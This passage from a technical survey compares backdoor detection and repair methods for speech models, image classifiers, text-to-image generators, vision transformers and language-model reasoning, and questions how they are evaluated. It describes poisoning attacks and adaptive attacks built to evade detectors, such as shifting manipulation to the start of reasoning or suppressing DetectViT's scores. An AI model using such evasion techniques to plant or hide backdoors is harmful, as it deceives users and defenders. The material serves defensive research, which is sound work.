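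STAR had an AUROC of at least 0.988 in all 30 tests on two models with 8 billion parameters, and its check took about 0.2 seconds or less. Its fixed threshold did less well, with an F1 of only 0.61 in one test where the AUROC was 0.9997. On Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, Chain-of-Scrutiny had a higher F1 than STAR in all nine tests on two arithmetic datasets and one commonsense dataset.

Park and colleagues also moved the manipulation to the start of the reasoning to exploit the words STAR skips. They argue that this evades STAR only by ruining the attack. But in one test with Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters), the attack success rate rose by 2.8 points, and STAR caught only 25% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. They haven't tested STAR on backdoors planted during training.

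### Speech: stable and fragile triggers (STEP)

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts input disturbance for speech models that return only a label, such as a speaker's name or a spoken command. The method, "stability-based trigger exposure profiling", looks for two opposite signs of a trigger, because an added tone may survive almost any change to the speech, whereas a trigger made from a room's echo may fail as soon as the acoustics change.

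The test for one recording has four steps:

1. Mix the recording with random clean speech at three strengths, five times each, and compute how often the label changes at each strength.
2. Apply 11 distortions that leave the words and the voice recognisable, such as noise, echo or a change of speed, and record which of them change the label.
3. Score each set of results by how much it differs from those of clean recordings.
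4. Combine the two scores and flag the recording if the result exceeds a threshold.

Three recordings might give these results:

| Recording | Label changes at the three mixing strengths | Distortions that change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20%, 80%, 100% | 1 of 11 |
| Added tone | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 of 11 |
| Room echo as trigger | 20%, 80%, 100% | 9 of 11 |

STEP exposes the tone by mixing and the echo by distortion. For step 3, the defender trains a one-class support vector machine on clean recordings, which learns the range of normal results without any triggered examples. The recordings don't need labels, because STEP only compares the model's outputs with each other.

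The combined score gives more weight to whichever score varies less on clean recordings. If $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are the variances of the mixing and distortion scores, the weight of the mixing score is

$$\beta=\frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2+1/\sigma_B^2}$$

With variances of 0.01 and 0.04, mixing gets a weight of 0.8 and distortion 0.2. Each test needs 26 altered recordings in addition to the original.

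Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on a network that identifies 251 speakers. They poisoned 20% of the training data, and each attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The table shows the AUROC of STEP and three of the detectors they adapted from images:

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.088 | 1.000 |
| Changed spectrum | 0.916 | 0.500 | 0.164 | 0.973 |
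| Emotional voice | 0.766 | 0.500 | 0.130 | 0.977 |
| Musical effect | 0.884 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Background sound | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.103 | 0.999 |
| Room echo | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.048 | 0.957 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.979 |

SCALE-UP fails because the speech model adjusts every recording to the same volume before classifying it. Clean and triggered recordings therefore both keep their labels when their volume is doubled. On another speaker-recognition model, which lacks this step, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.98. That test used only a tone-like trigger, so it doesn't show how well SCALE-UP would detect triggers such as an echo or an emotional voice.

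TeCo's results are harder to interpret. An AUROC of 0.048 means that reversing the detection rule would have worked well, except against the ultrasonic tone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distortions damage clean speech more than they damage the triggers. They also say TeCo looks for unusually consistent predictions, whereas Liu and colleagues' original test flags images whose predictions are affected unevenly by different kinds of damage. The low scores may therefore be partly due to a different version of the test.

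STEP needs both mixing and distortion. Mixing alone had an AUROC of 0.998 for the fixed tone but only 0.581 for the room echo, while distortion alone had 0.895 for the tone and 0.940 for the echo. At the threshold where STEP missed triggered recordings at the same rate as it wrongly flagged clean ones, that rate averaged 4.5%.

STEP also worked on other speech networks, though its average AUROC fell to about 0.92 on two simpler ones that recognise spoken commands. Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every recording that still activated the backdoor, but the test included no clean recordings, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

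They argue that an attacker would struggle to evade both checks, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion should also survive mixing, but they leave testing this to future work. An attacker would aim for a trigger that reacts to distortion and mixing as ordinary speech does.

### Text-to-image models: comparing the picture with the prompt (BlackMirror)

A backdoored image generator might draw a cat whenever the prompt asks for a dog and contains the trigger. Other backdoors add a small patch, impose a style or return one fixed picture. The earlier black-box detector UFID changes the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures stay unusually similar. This works when the backdoor returns a fixed picture, but pictures with a swapped animal can vary as much as clean ones.

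Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, check individual objects instead of the whole picture:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model, which can describe pictures, lists those in the generated image.
2. BlackMirror marks objects that appear only in the image or only in the prompt as suspicious.
3. It removes some of the objects that match from the prompt and generates five new images.
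4. The vision-language model estimates the probability that each suspicious object is present in each new image.
5. BlackMirror flags the prompt if any difference persists with an average probability above 0.999.

Suppose the prompt asks for a dog under an umbrella, and the image shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree. The umbrella matches the prompt, the cat and the tree are new, and the dog is missing. BlackMirror removes the umbrella from the prompt and generates five more images. If the tree appears in only one of them, it was probably a chance addition. If all five show a cat and no dog, BlackMirror flags the prompt.

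The defender needs no clean examples and no access to the generator's weights, but must run the two other models. BlackMirror also needs to know what kinds of change to look for, and runs separate checks for objects, patches and styles. Li and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with triggers in half of the prompts. Each cell shows the share of triggered prompts caught, followed by the share of clean prompts flagged:

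| Attack | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|
| Object, BadT2I | 76%, 52% | 90%, 14% |
| Object, EvilEdit | 67%, 38% | 86%, 10% |
| Object, PaaS | 74%, 52% | 96%, 0% |
| Object, Rickrolling | 100%, 60% | 100%, 4% |
| Fixed picture, VillanDiffusion | 83%, 0% | 100%, 28% |
| Patch, BadT2I | 84%, 60% | 96%, 16% |
| Style, Rickrolling | 65%, 68% | 100%, 20% |
| Style, BadT2I | 88%, 60% | 96%, 28% |

Li and colleagues write that false positives stay below 5% for object attacks such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, but the rates they report for these two are 14% and 10%. The average over all eight attacks is 15%, far too high for a service where triggers are rare. Some false alarms may come from the generator's normal behaviour. For example, if it adds the sea to nearly every picture of a beach, that difference also persists.

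The method has to repeat its check on extra generated images, because when Li and colleagues flagged every difference between prompt and picture without generating more images, the average false positive rate was 93%. This takes more computation, since each suspicious request requires six generated pictures instead of one.

### Consistency and other signals

MDP, STEP and BlackMirror all test how the model responds to a disturbed input, though they look for different things. BlackMirror checks for an unwanted change that persists, MDP for predictions that vary too much, and STEP for both unusual stability and unusual fragility. The other methods rely on something else:

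| Method | Access | What the defender must supply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive demonstrations | Text replies | A few correctly labelled examples | None; the examples are meant to correct the answer |
| BEAT | Text replies | A harmful question that the model refuses | A changed refusal |
| Self-feeding | Text replies | A way to recognise malicious output | Malicious output during a chain of replies |
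| STAR | Word probabilities | No clean examples | Reasoning that is likely only with the given prompt |

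## What the evaluations cover and how the defences compare

The defences for image classifiers need different kinds of access and very different amounts of clean data. In this table, "labels" and "probabilities" are what the defender receives for each query, and "weights" means full access to the model.

| Defence | Access | Clean images | What it scores | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | About 100, unlabelled | One input | 10 to 100 queries |
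| TeCo | Labels | None, or one to set the threshold | One input | At most 75 queries |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on Tiny ImageNet | One input | 5 queries |
| MSPC | Training set and weights | None | Each training image | Training a model and fitting a mask |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | 100, labelled | One input | Predictions from five altered models |
| DetectViT | Attention weights | 64 to 128, unlabelled, from any dataset | One input | Almost none |
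| B3D | Probabilities | 10,000 on CIFAR-10, or none | The model | Perhaps 32 million queries for ten classes |
| AEVA | Labels | 400 on CIFAR-10, 8,000 on Tiny ImageNet | The model | At least 720,000 queries for ten classes |
| Shapley Pruning | Weights | 10 on CIFAR-10, or none | Neurons | About 21 minutes on GTSRB |
| TTBD | Weights | None, but about 100 recent inputs, some with triggers | Inputs, then neurons | 10,000 predictions plus the Shapley estimates |

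Papers often state their data needs per class, but the total grows with the number of classes. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, SCALE-UP's 100 images per class would total 100,000, and Shapley Pruning's one image per class would total 1,000. Hou and colleagues used 100 images in total for IBD-PSC on every dataset. That is too few to include one image of each class in the 200-class ImageNet subset, yet they report an average AUROC of 0.990 there.

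The next table shows the tests that each defence's designers ran. The last column gives the results of attacks they built to evade their own defence.

| Defence | Datasets | Networks | Attacks | Attacks built to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB | Convolutional | Patches, a faint overlay, a source-specific trigger | Succeeded |
| TeCo | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet subset | Convolutional and transformer | 7 | Succeeded in part |
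| SCALE-UP | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet, VGG-19 | 6 | Succeeded |
| MSPC | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet subset | ResNet-18, small vision transformer | 8 | Failed once the owner trained a new model |
| IBD-PSC | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet subset | ResNet-18, PreActResNet18, MobileNet | 13 | Weakened it in some tests |
| DetectViT | Caltech-101, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-1K, COCO | Vision transformers | 9 | Succeeded, but with a much lower ASR |
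| B3D | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet subset | ResNet-18, VGG-16 | BadNets in the main tests | None known |
| AEVA | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet, DenseNet | 4 | Large and multiple triggers weakened it |
| Shapley Pruning | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, YouTubeFace | VGG, ResNet | 5 | None known |
| TTBD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet18, VGG19, DenseNet161 | 7 | Not tried |

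CIFAR-10 appears in every row except DetectViT's, and only DetectViT's designers used the full ImageNet-1K. The results in the last column depend on both the strength of the defence and how hard its designers tried. STRIP and SCALE-UP have the worst results in that column, but nobody knows whether TTBD would have done better.

### A review of 183 defence papers

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", reviews how researchers test backdoor defences. It covers the 181 papers on backdoor defence published at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, between 2018 and 2025. It adds STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which were published elsewhere but are the second and third most common methods that other papers compare themselves with. The list also includes TeCo, SCALE-UP, MSPC, IBD-PSC, AEVA, Shapley Pruning and TTBD. It otherwise leaves out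 journals and other conferences.

Abad and colleagues word one of their main findings in two ways. They write in the introduction that over 73% of defences "are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10", but in the conclusion that 73% "evaluate only on MNIST or CIFAR-10". A paper that used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would count towards the first figure but not the second.

The first wording is probably right. Abad and colleagues also write that most defences use three datasets, but a paper limited to MNIST and CIFAR-10 can use at most two. Eight defences from the tables also appear in their list, and all eight fit the first wording, while none fits the second. ImageNet-1K appears in about 20% of the papers.

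About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, with roughly 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures contradict Abad and colleagues' claim in their introduction that researchers almost never run such tests. The figures also count token tests the same as thorough ones. MSPC's designers tried one patch attack, whereas IBD-PSC's designers tried several kinds of evasion at different strengths.

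Abad and colleagues report that only about 5% of the 183 papers they reviewed, or about nine, give run times. This looks too low, because the papers on STRIP, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, Shapley Pruning and ANP all give them, and these five alone would make up more than half of the nine. Abad and colleagues may have counted only papers that treat run time as a main measure. Their complaint is still fair for some of the defences here, such as B3D, AEVA and TTBD.

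Many papers also omit clean accuracy. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. A low ASR means little without clean accuracy, because a defence can stop any backdoor by ruining the model. Most papers don't discuss how the method affects a model without a backdoor, though more have done so over the years.

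### Running the defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, NARCISSUS and AdvDoor, which uses the same kind of trigger as TUAP. The poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, with unpoisoned models as a control. The nearly 2,800 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

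Results on small, simple images often didn't carry over to large ones. PDB, in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's, did best on MNIST, keeping accuracy near 99% and the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, it didn't finish within ten hours. Only Meta-SIFT, the method that inspired MSPC, worked there, with an ASR of at most 1% and accuracy of 66–80%. All the others left the backdoor active or destroyed the model's accuracy.

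This success covers only three attacks, because NARCISSUS and AdvDoor had attack success rates below 2% on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, which left little for a defence to prevent.

The type of trigger mattered more on CIFAR-100. PDB and neural attention distillation brought the ASR to 1% or less for simple added triggers and kept accuracy at 60–70%. NARCISSUS was harder to stop, and the methods that stopped it cut accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part, achieved a better compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

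Abad and colleagues also repeated one test ten times, with a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stayed about the same for most methods, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A difference of a few points in ASR between two defences therefore means little if each result comes from a single run.

The evaluators left every defence at its default settings and acknowledge that this probably makes some look worse than they are. But a user who has never seen the attack can't choose much better settings, because the best ones depend on the attack.

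#### What happened to SCALE-UP

SCALE-UP is the only defence from the two tables above that Abad and colleagues reran. The results below average over networks and attacks:

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 0.6% | 20.2% | 33.4% |
| 0.5% | 62.2% | 48.6% | 17.1% | 78.9% |
| 1% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 19.6% | 84.7% |
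| 5% | 61.2% | 78.0% | 19.0% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 55.5% | 84.3% | 19.0% | 99.7% |

Without a defence or an attack, the same four networks average about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. SCALE-UP doesn't change the model, so the loss in accuracy must come from clean images that it flags. If each flagged clean image counts as an error, SCALE-UP rejected about 22% of the images that the CIFAR-100 models had classified correctly and about 71% of those that the ImageNet-1K models had. Hou et al. and Huang et al. also measured high false positive rates for SCALE-UP.

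The ASR figures are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100, the attacks' ASR averaged about 74% without a defence, and SCALE-UP's four values for poisoned models average 68%. If a flagged image counted as a failed attack, SCALE-UP would have caught less than a tenth of the triggered images while rejecting a far larger share of the clean ones. That would contradict nearly every other test of the method.

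Abad and colleagues more likely calculated the ASR only for images that passed the filter, since they write that the backdoor stays active on the samples that filters like SCALE-UP let through. If so, the ASR would stay high however many triggered images the filter caught. The result supports earlier findings about false alarms but doesn't show how many triggered images SCALE-UP misses.

The table lists an ASR of 33.4% for unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models, which looks like an error or the effect of a very small sample. With 1,000 classes, a model without a backdoor should almost never give a triggered image the attacker's label.

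### Why detection and repair scores can't share a ranking

SCALE-UP has an average AUROC of 0.928 on CIFAR-10, and Shapley Pruning reduces the ASR of BadNets to 0.06% on the same dataset. We can't tell from these numbers which method protects a user better, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, while ASR measures how often a model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Abbasi and colleagues therefore list detection rates, false positive rates and delay as measures for detectors, separately from ASR and clean accuracy.

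A defender who has chosen a threshold can bring the two closer together. Suppose an attack succeeds on 980 of 1,000 triggered images, and a detector flags 95% of them, whether or not the attack works. Of the 50 images that pass, 49 get the target label:

| How to count | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Only images that pass the filter | 49 of 50 | 98% |
| All triggered images | 49 of 1,000 | 4.9% |

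Only the second figure is comparable with the ASR after a repair. An equivalent figure can be calculated for clean images. If the model has an accuracy of 94% and the detector flags 2% of clean images at random, the user gets a correct answer for about 92% of all clean images.

A detector and a repaired model with the same two figures behave differently in use. The detector withholds an answer for the images it flags, so somebody can look at them. The repaired model always answers and gives no warning when it is wrong, but it may also give a triggered image its correct label, which a detector can't do. A clinic with a doctor on hand may prefer a withheld answer, whereas a car at a junction needs an answer.

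AUROC alone isn't enough for this conversion, because it doesn't fix a threshold. Two detectors with the same AUROC can let through very different numbers of triggered images at the false positive rate the user will accept.

The detection rate of a model-level test such as AEVA is a share of models, so an AUROC of 0.93 for AEVA does not measure the same thing as an AUROC of 0.93 for SCALE-UP, which tests individual inputs.

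### When triggers are rare

AUROC can also make a detector look far more useful than it is. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs with a trigger, $t$ the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The next table assumes 100,000 inputs, 100 of them with a trigger, and a detector that catches 95% of triggers. The rates are all illustrative. The AUROC column assumes the simplest ROC curve with these rates, which is two straight lines that meet at the point for the detector's threshold.

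| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 19,980 | 0.47% | 0.875 |
| 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 0.965 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 0.975 |

From the second row to the third, the AUROC rises by only 0.01, while false alarms fall by 95%. AUROC weights all false positive rates from 0% to 100% equally, so the range below 1%, where a busy service would have to operate, makes up a hundredth of the score. A detector that caught nothing until it had flagged 1% of clean images, and then caught everything, would have an AUROC of 0.99.

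Even a defence with a near-perfect AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when triggered inputs are rare. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC has an AUROC that rounds to 1.000, but at its standard threshold it flags about 1.7% of clean images. If it caught every trigger and one input in a thousand had one, about 5.5% of its alarms would be real, and its reported F1 of 0.967 would drop to about 0.1. The high AUROC suggests that a better threshold exists, but a defender who has never seen a triggered image can't easily find it.

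Small test sets can't reliably measure false positive rates as low as 0.1%. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean images in each test of STRIP. A detector with that rate would flag two of them on average, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by half.

The same arithmetic applies to whole models. AEVA wrongly flags 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 models and catches about 93% of those with a label-consistent backdoor. If one downloaded model in a hundred had such a backdoor (again, only an illustration), about 17% of the models AEVA flagged would actually be backdoored. A firm can tolerate these false alarms more easily, because it checks few models and can examine a flagged one further or choose another.

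### Test conditions that favour consistency tests

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all depend on a trigger that dominates the prediction, and their designers usually tested them on backdoors with very dominant triggers. When Guo and colleagues first studied how predictions change with brightness, they poisoned many images to reach an ASR of at least 99%. In their main test of low poisoning rates, Hou and colleagues went down to 2% and kept the ASR above 80%. They tested lower rates separately and found that WaNet became harder to detect.

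Many attacks are weaker than this outside CIFAR-10. In Abad and colleagues' experiments without a defence, WaNet's ASR averaged about 43% on CIFAR-100, and BadNets reached about 81% on ImageNet-1K. When triggers often fail, the AUROC can depend heavily on whether the test includes inputs whose triggers failed, as it did for SCALE-UP at low poisoning rates. Researchers should therefore report whether they include these inputs.

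The poisoning rates were often high too. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common rates in the literature. The main tests of TeCo, MSPC and IBD-PSC all used 10%, which is 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, and those of SCALE-UP used 5–10%. An attacker may be able to add only a few hundred images to a public collection. The tests of Shapley Pruning used 1%, but this isn't necessarily harder for a repair method, since a backdoor learned from fewer images may also be easier to remove.

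Testing on equal numbers of triggered and clean images raises F1 and precision but doesn't affect AUROC. Huang and colleagues used a somewhat more realistic mixture, with triggers in 5% of the test images, though this is still fifty times the rate in the example above.

The effect of image size is harder to judge, because the datasets with larger images also have more classes. MSPC's lower false alarm rate on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200 probably comes from the number of classes. Larger images don't always make detection harder. In Hou and colleagues' tests, SCALE-UP had a higher AUROC for BadNets on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-10, but a much lower one for the input-aware attack. To separate the effect of image size from that of class count, researchers would have to shrink the same pictures to several sizes and keep the classes the same.

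Most experiments also use a single target label. This suits both model-level tests that look for one outlier class and detectors such as TeCo, which do worse when triggered images have many different targets.

According to the review, researchers most often test defences on networks from the ResNet family. This is a particular concern for methods that rely on one part of the architecture, such as IBD-PSC and the data-free version of Shapley Pruning, which both rely on batch normalisation. Even a defence that uses only the model's predicted labels can fail on an unfamiliar network, as TeCo did on VGG19.

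### Vision transformers and large images

Vision transformers now serve as the image-reading part of many models that combine pictures and text, so a defence that works only on convolutional networks has limited use. Huang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP and TeCo on transformers alongside their own DetectViT. BadViT and TrojViT attack DeiT, a family of vision transformers for classification, and BadCLIP attacks the image-and-text model CLIP. All three use a patch that the attacker has optimised for the model. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the share of clean images flagged:

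| Attack and dataset | TeCo | SCALE-UP | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT, Caltech-101 | 0.63, 62% | 0.81, 31% | 1.00, 1.6% |
| TrojViT, Tiny ImageNet | 0.51, 52% | 0.74, 42% | 0.95, 5.9% |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet-1K | 0.89, 40% | 0.66, 65% | 1.00, 0.2% |

Neither label-only test would be practical at these false positive rates. SCALE-UP does better than TeCo on the first two attacks and worse on the third, but TeCo did better overall in Hou and colleagues' tests on convolutional networks. A customer with label-only access therefore can't choose between them on accuracy alone. SCALE-UP is much faster. It took 0.02 to 0.07 seconds per image on one graphics card, while TeCo took 1.8 to 4.3 seconds, partly because some of its distortions, such as blurring, are slow to compute.

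DetectViT's lead is large, but its best figure depends on a favourable choice of calibration images. Its false positive rate for BadCLIP was 0.17% when thresholds were set with 128 nature photographs from iNaturalist. With 128 images from six other collections, the rate was between 2.65% and 8.52%. If one input in a thousand had a trigger, about 37% of alarms would be real at the lowest of these rates and about 1.2% at the highest. A defender without triggered examples wouldn't know which collection to choose.

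Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who train the model to keep DetectViT's two scores low. Against BadCLIP, this reduced detection to 0.3%, but the ASR fell from nearly 100% to 15%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signals without destroying the attack. Their result is less clear-cut for BadVision, which attacks the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. After the attacker suppressed just one of the scores, DetectViT caught none of the triggered images, and the attack still worked 35% of the time with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary captions. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

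SCALE-UP and TeCo can't check LLaVA because they need labels to compare and LLaVA returns sentences. Huang and colleagues expect DetectViT to fail when the trigger is a natural feature that was absent from the training data. DetectViT also requires a transformer with a summary token, which some designs lack.

Abad and colleagues' experiments suggest that other defences also work less well on transformers. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences that preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks greatly reduced that of the transformer. But Meta-SIFT worked well with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, and MSPC detected BadNets well on a small transformer.

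Guo and colleagues designed SCALE-UP for customers of prediction services, but they tested it on networks they had trained themselves. Hou and colleagues also ran the models on their own machines, as did Huang and colleagues. These experiments don't show how a commercial service would respond, since it might limit queries, compress every picture or correct the brightness before classifying. Correcting the brightness could undo much of SCALE-UP's scaling, as adjusting the volume cancelled the scaling in speech models.
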